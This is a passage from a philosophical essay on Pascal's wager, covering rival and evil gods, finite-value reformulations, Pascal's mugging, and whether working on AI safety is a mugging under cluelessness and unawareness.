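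Duncan's moral argument also does not count against an evil god, since injustice is no evidence against an unjust being. Duncan admits this when he considers imperfect gods and demons. He answers that an imperfect god who favoured Christians would not be the god of Christian tradition, so scripture would not support him. Since neither scripture nor morality distinguishes them, an imperfect god who favours Christians and one who favours sceptics are on equal terms.

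Law's deceiver complicates this answer. If an evil god wrote the scriptures to deceive, they do support an evil god of some kind, and a god who lied to Christians about his character may also have lied about saving them. Duncan's limit of a fraction of 1 percent applies to the perfect god who saves only believers, not to the evil god who betrays them, so the evil god could be the more probable of the two. But an evil god has no wish to reward intellectual honesty, which was Duncan's reason for thinking a perfect god might favour sceptics. An evil god gives a non-believer a new rival to add to the decision table, but the god's motives are so obscure that his probability is harder to estimate than that of the gods already there.

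### The gods that remain

Oppy argues that similar rivals would remain even if a theist proved that an evil god is impossible. He considers an argument much like Weaver's, which appeals to the motives that moral knowledge would give an all-knowing god. He doubts the argument but grants it for the sake of discussion. There could still be a being he calls God′, who is perfectly evil and otherwise as much like God as possible. God′ lacks some moral knowledge and so is not quite all-knowing or all-powerful. The case for God′ is about as good as the case for the original evil god, and if God′ fails too, Oppy says "there are plenty of standbys waiting in the wings".

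The possibility of a lesser evil god matters more for the wager than for Law's challenge. An opposite-payoff god needs only enough power to run an afterlife and a policy of treating believers worse than nonbelievers. He need not be all-powerful, all-knowing or maximally evil, so the arguments that a maximally evil god is impossible could all succeed without making a lesser one any less probable.

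Lataster multiplies the alternatives further by proposing an endless series of possible gods, each knowing one more fact than the last, which leaves the traditional God with almost no share of the probability. He adds that a slight advantage in simplicity may not outweigh all the rivals combined. But most of these gods have no bearing on whether to believe. A god who knows one fact fewer but saves the same people counts on the believer's side, and one with no interest in the afterlife counts for neither side. The wager requires adding up the gods who favour the religion in question and subtracting those who favour non-belief.

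Anyone defending the wager against all the alternatives would have to argue that they are more complicated than God, or too contrived to take seriously. Oppy thinks that such judgments depend on what else a person believes. On his view, reasonable theists will find God the simplest hypothesis, and reasonable non-theists will find him no simpler than his rivals. If he is right, the tie-breaker works best for people who already believe, whereas Pascal meant to persuade people who do not.

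### Defences that keep the infinite reward

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, agree that probability matters but keep the idea of an endless afterlife. They compare two heavens, one that repeats a mildly pleasant moment forever and one that repeats the happiest moment of a person's life. Both are infinitely good on the usual arithmetic, yet anybody would prefer the second. They therefore give each moment a finite value, calculate each option's expected utility over longer and longer periods, and see what value the ratio between these utilities approaches.

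They illustrate the method with a man called Peter, who gives atheism a probability of 50 percent, universal salvation 20 percent, Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism 3 percent each, and Christianity 1 percent. The rest goes to two views with long but finite afterlives. On every view, those who choose correctly receive 10 units of happiness a year. The penalty for a wrong choice is 10 units a year, or 20 if Islam or Christianity is true, but there is no penalty if universal salvation is true. Atheism has the highest expected utility after a century and the lowest after 10,000 years. In the long run, the expected utilities of atheism, Christianity, Mormonism and Islam approach the ratio 2:3:4:5, and Hinduism's equals Mormonism's, so Peter should choose Islam.

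Choosing Islam over atheism changes Peter's outcome only if Islam is true, in which case he gains 10 units a year instead of losing 20. At a probability of 0.03, Islam is therefore worth 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 units a year more than atheism. Universal salvation does not affect the ranking. Replacing it in Peter's list with Law's universal tormentor, at the same probability and with 10 units of pain a year, would lower every total by 4 and leave the order unchanged.

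Opposite payoffs do affect the order. Jackson and Rogers take their example from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, who imagined undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain. This hypothesis, which Jackson and Rogers call Atheism+, reverses the payoffs without any god. They accept that a person who finds it probable enough should remain an atheist, but expect most people to find some religion more probable. With 10 units of pleasure or pain a year, Atheism+ would need a probability of 4.5 percent to match Islam in Peter's case.

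Suppose instead that each exclusive religion on Peter's list is opposed by its own evil god, who has the opposite payoffs and is two-thirds as probable as the religion. Islam's lead over atheism falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Mormonism's from 0.6 to 0.2 and Christianity's from 0.3 to 0.1. All three still beat atheism, in the same order. Under Jackson and Rogers's method, as under Duncan's, an opposing god who is only roughly as probable reduces the advantage of belief but doesn't change the choice.

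They are less convincing on which gods to include. They say, correctly, that every decision table has to leave out some possibilities, including a table about religion. But including Islam's god while leaving out his opposite settles the dispute in advance. They also discuss a worry they attribute to Homer Simpson, that by going to the wrong church we may be making the true god "madder and madder". They reply by comparing two children whose parents are celebrating a wedding anniversary. One brings a present that isn't quite right, and the other ignores the invitation and denies that the parents exist. The first child is obviously better, but the comparison only works if the parents want to be loved, and an evil god may not want that.

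Jackson concludes from this approach that atheism and agnosticism are irrational if it is more probable that at least one traditional religion is true than that atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. This condition is too weak, because the particular religion a person chooses must be more probable than the reversed afterlife. Suppose that ten exclusive religions have a probability of 1 percent each and the reversed afterlife has 5 percent. The probability that one of the religions is true is then 10 percent, twice that of the reversed afterlife. But a wagerer can choose only one religion, and so has a 1 percent chance of heaven, while an atheist has a 5 percent chance.

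Paul Bartha has tried to exclude perverse gods altogether, in work that Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* examines. He assigns salvation a value of 1 and everything else 0, then adjusts each god's probability according to the expected value of wagering on that god. Suppose that a jealous god who saves only his own followers and a generous god who saves everybody start with a probability of one half each. Wagering on the jealous god always brings salvation, while wagering on the generous god brings it half the time. The jealous god's probability rises to two-thirds after one adjustment and six-sevenths after two, and it keeps rising towards 1.

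This rule alone does not save the wager, because it can favour atheism in a case where a perverse god rewards non-believers. Bartha therefore also requires that the final probabilities remain stable when any further god is introduced, and he argues that only jealous gods meet this test. One general worry about the wager that Oppy lists is that the value of an outcome may never be a good enough reason to change one's estimate of its probability. That worry seems especially serious here, since the generous god loses nearly all his probability without any evidence against him.

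### Practical reasons for preferring a good god

Scrutton (2016), in *Why not believe in an evil God?*, also appeals to the consequences of belief, but to those in this life. She grants Law's claim that the evidence for the two gods is equal. Her argument relies on "pragmatic encroachment", the theory that what is at stake for a person affects whether a belief is justified. For example, someone who remembers her bank opening on a Saturday two weeks ago may be justified in believing that it will open this Saturday if little depends on it. If her mother will go hungry unless the money arrives, the same memory may not be enough to justify the belief.

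Scrutton then cites studies of religion and health among people coping with bereavement or divorce. Those who suspected demons were involved tended to be more distressed, and those who saw a benevolent purpose in events tended to cope better. An all-powerful evil god should be worse to believe in than a demon, because nobody could hope for his defeat. She suggests that belief in a good god may have better moral consequences as well. If the evidence is equal, these benefits make the good god the more reasonable choice.

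The evidence is indirect, since hardly anyone in the studies believed in an evil god, and most were Christians or lived in largely Christian societies. Scrutton describes an exception, the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who believed in two rather unpleasant gods and chased them away with firebrands and abuse during all-night dances. Anthropologists reported that the Ju/'hoansi laughed at stories of the creator's incest and cannibalism, enjoyed the dances and lived in one of the most equal societies known.

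Lancaster-Thomas places a burden of proof on the monotheist, and Scrutton's argument meets it only for people who accept pragmatic encroachment. Scrutton also says that the argument does not make belief in a good god more reasonable than atheism. This seriously limits its use for the wager, because Pascal's non-believer is not considering worshipping an evil god.

If believing in a good god also made people happier, the benefit would reduce c, the worldly loss from belief, without affecting H. Jackson and Rogers say that finite goods matter only for breaking ties among infinite ones, and the earlier example gives the same result for a very large finite reward. If the two gods were equally probable, a benefit of 101 would make belief the better choice by turning a loss of 100 into a gain of 1. If their probabilities differed by 1 percent, the same benefit would raise belief's advantage from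 9,900 to 10,001.

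## Opposite payoffs in Pascal's mugging and in AI-risk priorities, 2007 to 2026

A wager like Pascal's needs neither a god nor an infinite reward. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises a vast but finite reward, which he has only a tiny probability of delivering. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post in which the stranger instead demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high.

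A few symbols are enough to define this number. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, assigns a lower probability to a hypothesis when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. Adding an arrow to the notation lengthens the program only slightly but increases the number of victims enormously, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Yudkowsky accepted that the many-gods objection defeats the original wager. He wrote that infinities "are all the same size", so it is easy to argue that the rewards of rival gods cancel. With finite stakes, they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. He worried about an AI that did these calculations faithfully, because the slightest imbalance between the chances of saving and killing 3^^^^3 people would outweigh everything else it considered. He had no solution, though he would sooner have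 doubted his grasp of rationality than paid the mugger.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that either the mugger is not an ordinary person, and facts about people may not apply to him, or he is a person who has opened with an outrageous lie. His word is then very weak evidence, but the stakes are so large that even very weak evidence is enough to favor paying.

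In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping whatever promise he makes, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 expected happy days, or 99 after subtracting the one Pascal gives up with his wallet. Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his magical powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

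### The many-muggers reply

Pascal can defend himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises, but Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* to show why this is harder than it looks. Their Pascal assigns a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) to the mugger keeping a promise of x days of bliss, so the expected value of any single promise is less than a millionth of a day. He also estimates a 1/2^x chance that the mugger will promise x days.

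The mugger then introduces his boss, who has arranged for 2^x other muggers to promise the same x days silently. The crowd exactly offsets Pascal's factor of 1/2^x. Each very large promise now adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected value. Since there is no largest promise, the total grows without limit, even when divided by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for doubts about the crowd. Pascal can make the total finite again by choosing a probability that falls exponentially, but he admits his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

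Hiller and Hasan's own solution keeps expected utility and the original probability. A mysterious stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused the mugger. If the chance of this is also one in 10 quadrillion, the expected values are:

- Pay: 100 − 1 = 99 days
- Refuse: 100 days

In Bostrom's version, refusing was worth nothing because Pascal counted remote possibilities only when he valued paying. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger tricks him into this by making an offer, which draws attention to one improbable reward for paying while equally improbable rewards for refusing go unnoticed.

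Hiller and Hasan require only that each remote outcome of paying has a counterpart among the outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and the same value. The paired outcomes need not be identical. For example, if Pascal hands over the wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and land in the mugger's sink. That is less likely if Pascal keeps the wallet, but then it might fly into Pascal's own sink instead.

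They do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A drive to the shops has a slight chance of making the world worse through its greenhouse gases and a smaller chance of making it better. The two don't cancel, so the risk counts against frivolous drives. The mugger might also knock Pascal out, though the chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of a second is negligible. Stepping back makes a blow less likely at every instant, so Pascal steps back. This approach has an advantage over a rule that discards every probability below some threshold. Such a rule could dismiss a serious danger because someone had divided it into small enough parts.

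### Equal chances or no reason to think them unequal

As with an enormous finite heaven, the reply works only if the two probabilities are very nearly equal. With Bostrom's figures, paying is better if the reward for refusing is more than 1 percent less probable than the reward for paying. If both rewards were a million times as large and the probabilities stayed the same, a gap of more than one part in 100 million would make paying better.

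Hiller and Hasan's stranger claims only that Pascal has "no reason" to assign more expected value to one side, not that the chances are equal. He allows that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and concedes that if the expected values did differ, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

Inferring that probabilities are equal because we have no reason to think them unequal requires a principle of indifference, by which possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish get the same probability. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why many philosophers distrust this principle. Suppose we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one quarter if we divide them into red,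 blue, yellow and green.

Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true, because medical statistics, among other things, depends on one. She trusts the principle where every story about an action's effects has a "precise counterpart". For example, moving your hand to the left might disturb the air and eventually cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, but so might keeping it still, and nothing makes one story more plausible than the other.

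The mugger's offer has no exact counterpart, because he has promised to reward payment and would break his word by rewarding refusal. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly bother with a wallet, so the request is evidence that he has no such powers. This is a good reason to think his reward less likely than it first seemed, and it helps their case if the reward for refusing would come from somebody else. But if either reward would come from the mugger, it lowers the probability of both equally. If he does have the powers, his promise still favours paying. Hiller and Hasan have shown that Bostrom's Pascal left the possible reward for refusing out of his calculation, but they haven't shown that the expected rewards for refusing and paying are equal.

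### A mugging by the future

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) replaces magic with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague. He says the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines, but will lose its electricity unless it sells one more pint. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and of the rest of the story at one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. Earth could support about 10 quadrillion future people, so buying the mugger a pint saves 10 expected lives. The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause. Even if the chance of that is 99 percent, the pint still saves a tenth of an expected life.

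The mugger then warns Pascal that every action carries some risk of this kind. One of two routes to the supermarket passes a diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally strange story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a rash mood, whereas the shop near the diplomats uses a calming blue. He hopes the risks "balance out" and he can shop where he likes. The mugger answers that two stories need not be equally plausible just because we can tell both, and that the smallest difference decides the matter.

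Hiller and Hasan say that their reply defeats Balfour's argument only to the extent that these tiny risks are symmetrical with others that nobody has considered. They believe some are, but don't argue for it. Balfour's mugger is right that the risks of the two routes are unlikely to match exactly. He first tells Pascal to use the shop farther from the diplomats, but after hearing about the packaging he no longer says which route is safer, so Pascal knows that one route is better but not which one.

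### AI risk and the chance of making a difference

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, face a similar calculation about AI. Some work on AI safety, which includes research and policy meant to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Critics sometimes call this a Pascal's mugging, because any one person has little chance of averting the catastrophe. Defenders often reply that it can't be one, because the catastrophe itself is quite likely.

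A story from online discussions shows the flaw in that reply. In the story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Hell has a probability of 50 percent, but this is still a mugging, because the relevant probability is that paying the stranger makes a difference, and he almost certainly can't influence God's coin. The same test applies to AI safety, although someone who can reach a politician or the head of a laboratory through a few acquaintances has a far better chance of making a difference than the stranger does.

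The probability also depends on who is choosing. A government deciding whether to regulate AI may have a substantial chance of preventing a disaster, even if no single researcher does. Small individual chances can add up. If 10,000 people each lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 million, and their contributions were additive, together they would lower it by one in a thousand.

Making a difference can mean making things worse, so the chance of causing a catastrophe belongs in the calculation too. In this invented example, a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a career in AI safety has a 3 in a billion chance of averting it:

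| Chance of causing the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 16 |
| 2.9 in a billion | 0.8 |
| 3 in a billion | 0 |
| 4 in a billion | −8 |

If the chance of doing harm is 1 in a billion, the net chance of helping is 2 in a billion, and multiplying it by eight billion people gives 16 expected lives saved. If the chance of harm is 2.9 in a billion, the result is only 0.8. AI safety would therefore be a better choice than a career certain to save five people in the first case, but a worse one in the second. Near-equality between the chances of helping and harming matters more here than it does with the mugger, because the stakes are smaller. If we add Balfour's 10 quadrillion future people, the 0.8 becomes about a million, and even a tiny difference between the two chances again outweighs the five certain lives.

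Effective altruists have proposed a reversal test, under which an argument for an action should be treated as a mugging and ignored if it supports an incompatible action equally well. The argument of Bostrom's mugger fails because an unseen "anti-mugger" might reward refusal. A politician's call for everyone to stamp their left foot also fails if stamping is as likely to destroy the country as to save it, although finding out which foot to stamp might be worthwhile. The case for early AI safety research may fail too, since the research could accidentally make AI more powerful or commit the field to mistaken ideas. The original example assumed that human-level AI had a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years. That figure is now far too low, but research could backfire however soon the technology arrives.

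One reply is that people who try to achieve something are generally more likely to bring it about than to prevent it. A robber with a gun might be planning to shoot only those who hand over their money, but it is still sensible to hand it over. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that backfiring is as likely as success merely because it is possible, but it does not settle cases where there are specific reasons to expect harm. Good intentions are weak evidence that a project will do good when its main effects depend on how competitors and governments respond.

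### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Greaves distinguishes cases in which opposite effects cancel from cases in which they don't. She calls our cluelessness "simple" when we have no evidence connecting an action to some remote effect. Helping an old lady across the road changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and one of their descendants might be a murderous dictator. But not helping her might equally lead to such a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel when we calculate expected value.

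The good and bad effects of an action probably won't actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The average final position is the starting point, but a walk 100 times as long typically ends about ten times as far away from it. One choice will almost certainly turn out much better than the other, though nobody can predict which.

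"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects future population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. No plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

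Greaves does not discuss AI, but the dispute over safety-minded AI laboratories fits her description. A careful company at the frontier may develop better safety methods and show its rivals how to use them. It may also intensify the race and lead to dangerous systems being built sooner. These are different causal claims, each with some evidence behind it. The worry about racing would exist even if nobody had argued that such companies help, whereas the anti-mugger is there only because someone reversed the mugger's promise.

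The two kinds of cluelessness are not always easy to tell apart. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Balfour's two shops, for example, are hard to classify. There are reasons to avoid both the envoy and the orange packaging, but they are so slight that most people would not count them as evidence.

Greaves, like Oppy, explores using ranges of probabilities when evidence conflicts. Suppose that the chance of averting a catastrophe is 3 in a billion, as before, but the chance of causing one could be anything from 1 to 4 in a billion. The expected result runs from 16 lives saved to 8 lost. A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better across the whole range, so it permits both working on AI safety and staying out. A restrictive rule forbids any action that some alternative beats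 anywhere in the range, so it forbids both. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical answer that a rational person should settle on one figure and act on it.

### Effects nobody has thought of

These calculations assume that we can at least list the important possibilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't, because we have not conceived of many of the futures that matter. He tries to extend expected value to include them and concludes that the results are too imprecise for comparing strategies to improve the world as a whole.

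DiGiovanni thinks we can no longer assume that these unknown effects cancel once we discover a new consideration. If we learn of an unexpected way in which AI safety work could do harm, we should also revise our view of what else we may have missed, and the revisions may not cancel.

This alone does not refute the assumption. Suppose a coin lands on one side 90 percent of the time, but we don't know which side. The probability of heads is 50 percent on the first toss, and if that toss lands heads, it rises to 82 percent for the next. The two sides are no longer equally likely, but it was right to treat them that way before the first toss. DiGiovanni's stronger point is that, unlike before that toss, we already have evidence about the far future, and it points in several directions. Treating that evidence as perfectly balanced would claim more precision than we have.

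Some critics respond with another wager. They argue that if we are clueless, it makes no difference what we do, so we may as well act as if we were not. DiGiovanni answers that even if we are clueless about total consequences, we still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, and these could favour a different choice.

The Effective Altruism Forum invited criticism of his argument in an essay contest in August 2026, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that some actions are worse than a random choice between others. Suppose that, on one set of probabilities, funding a safety laboratory saves 10 expected lives and campaigning for a pause in AI development saves none. On a rival set these figures are reversed, and staying out saves 4 on both. Funding and campaigning are each worse than staying out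 on one of the sets, but tossing a coin between them saves 5 expected lives on both. We can therefore reject staying out, even though we can't choose between the other two.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed that preferences should come in degrees, so that a single dissenting estimate does not make two actions incomparable. One way is to compare the midpoints of the actions' ranges of results. In the example where the result ranges from 16 lives saved to 8 lost, the midpoint is 4 saved, which mildly favours working on AI safety. But if the highest plausible chance of causing the catastrophe is 5 in a billion instead of 4, the worst result is 16 lives lost and the midpoint falls to zero.
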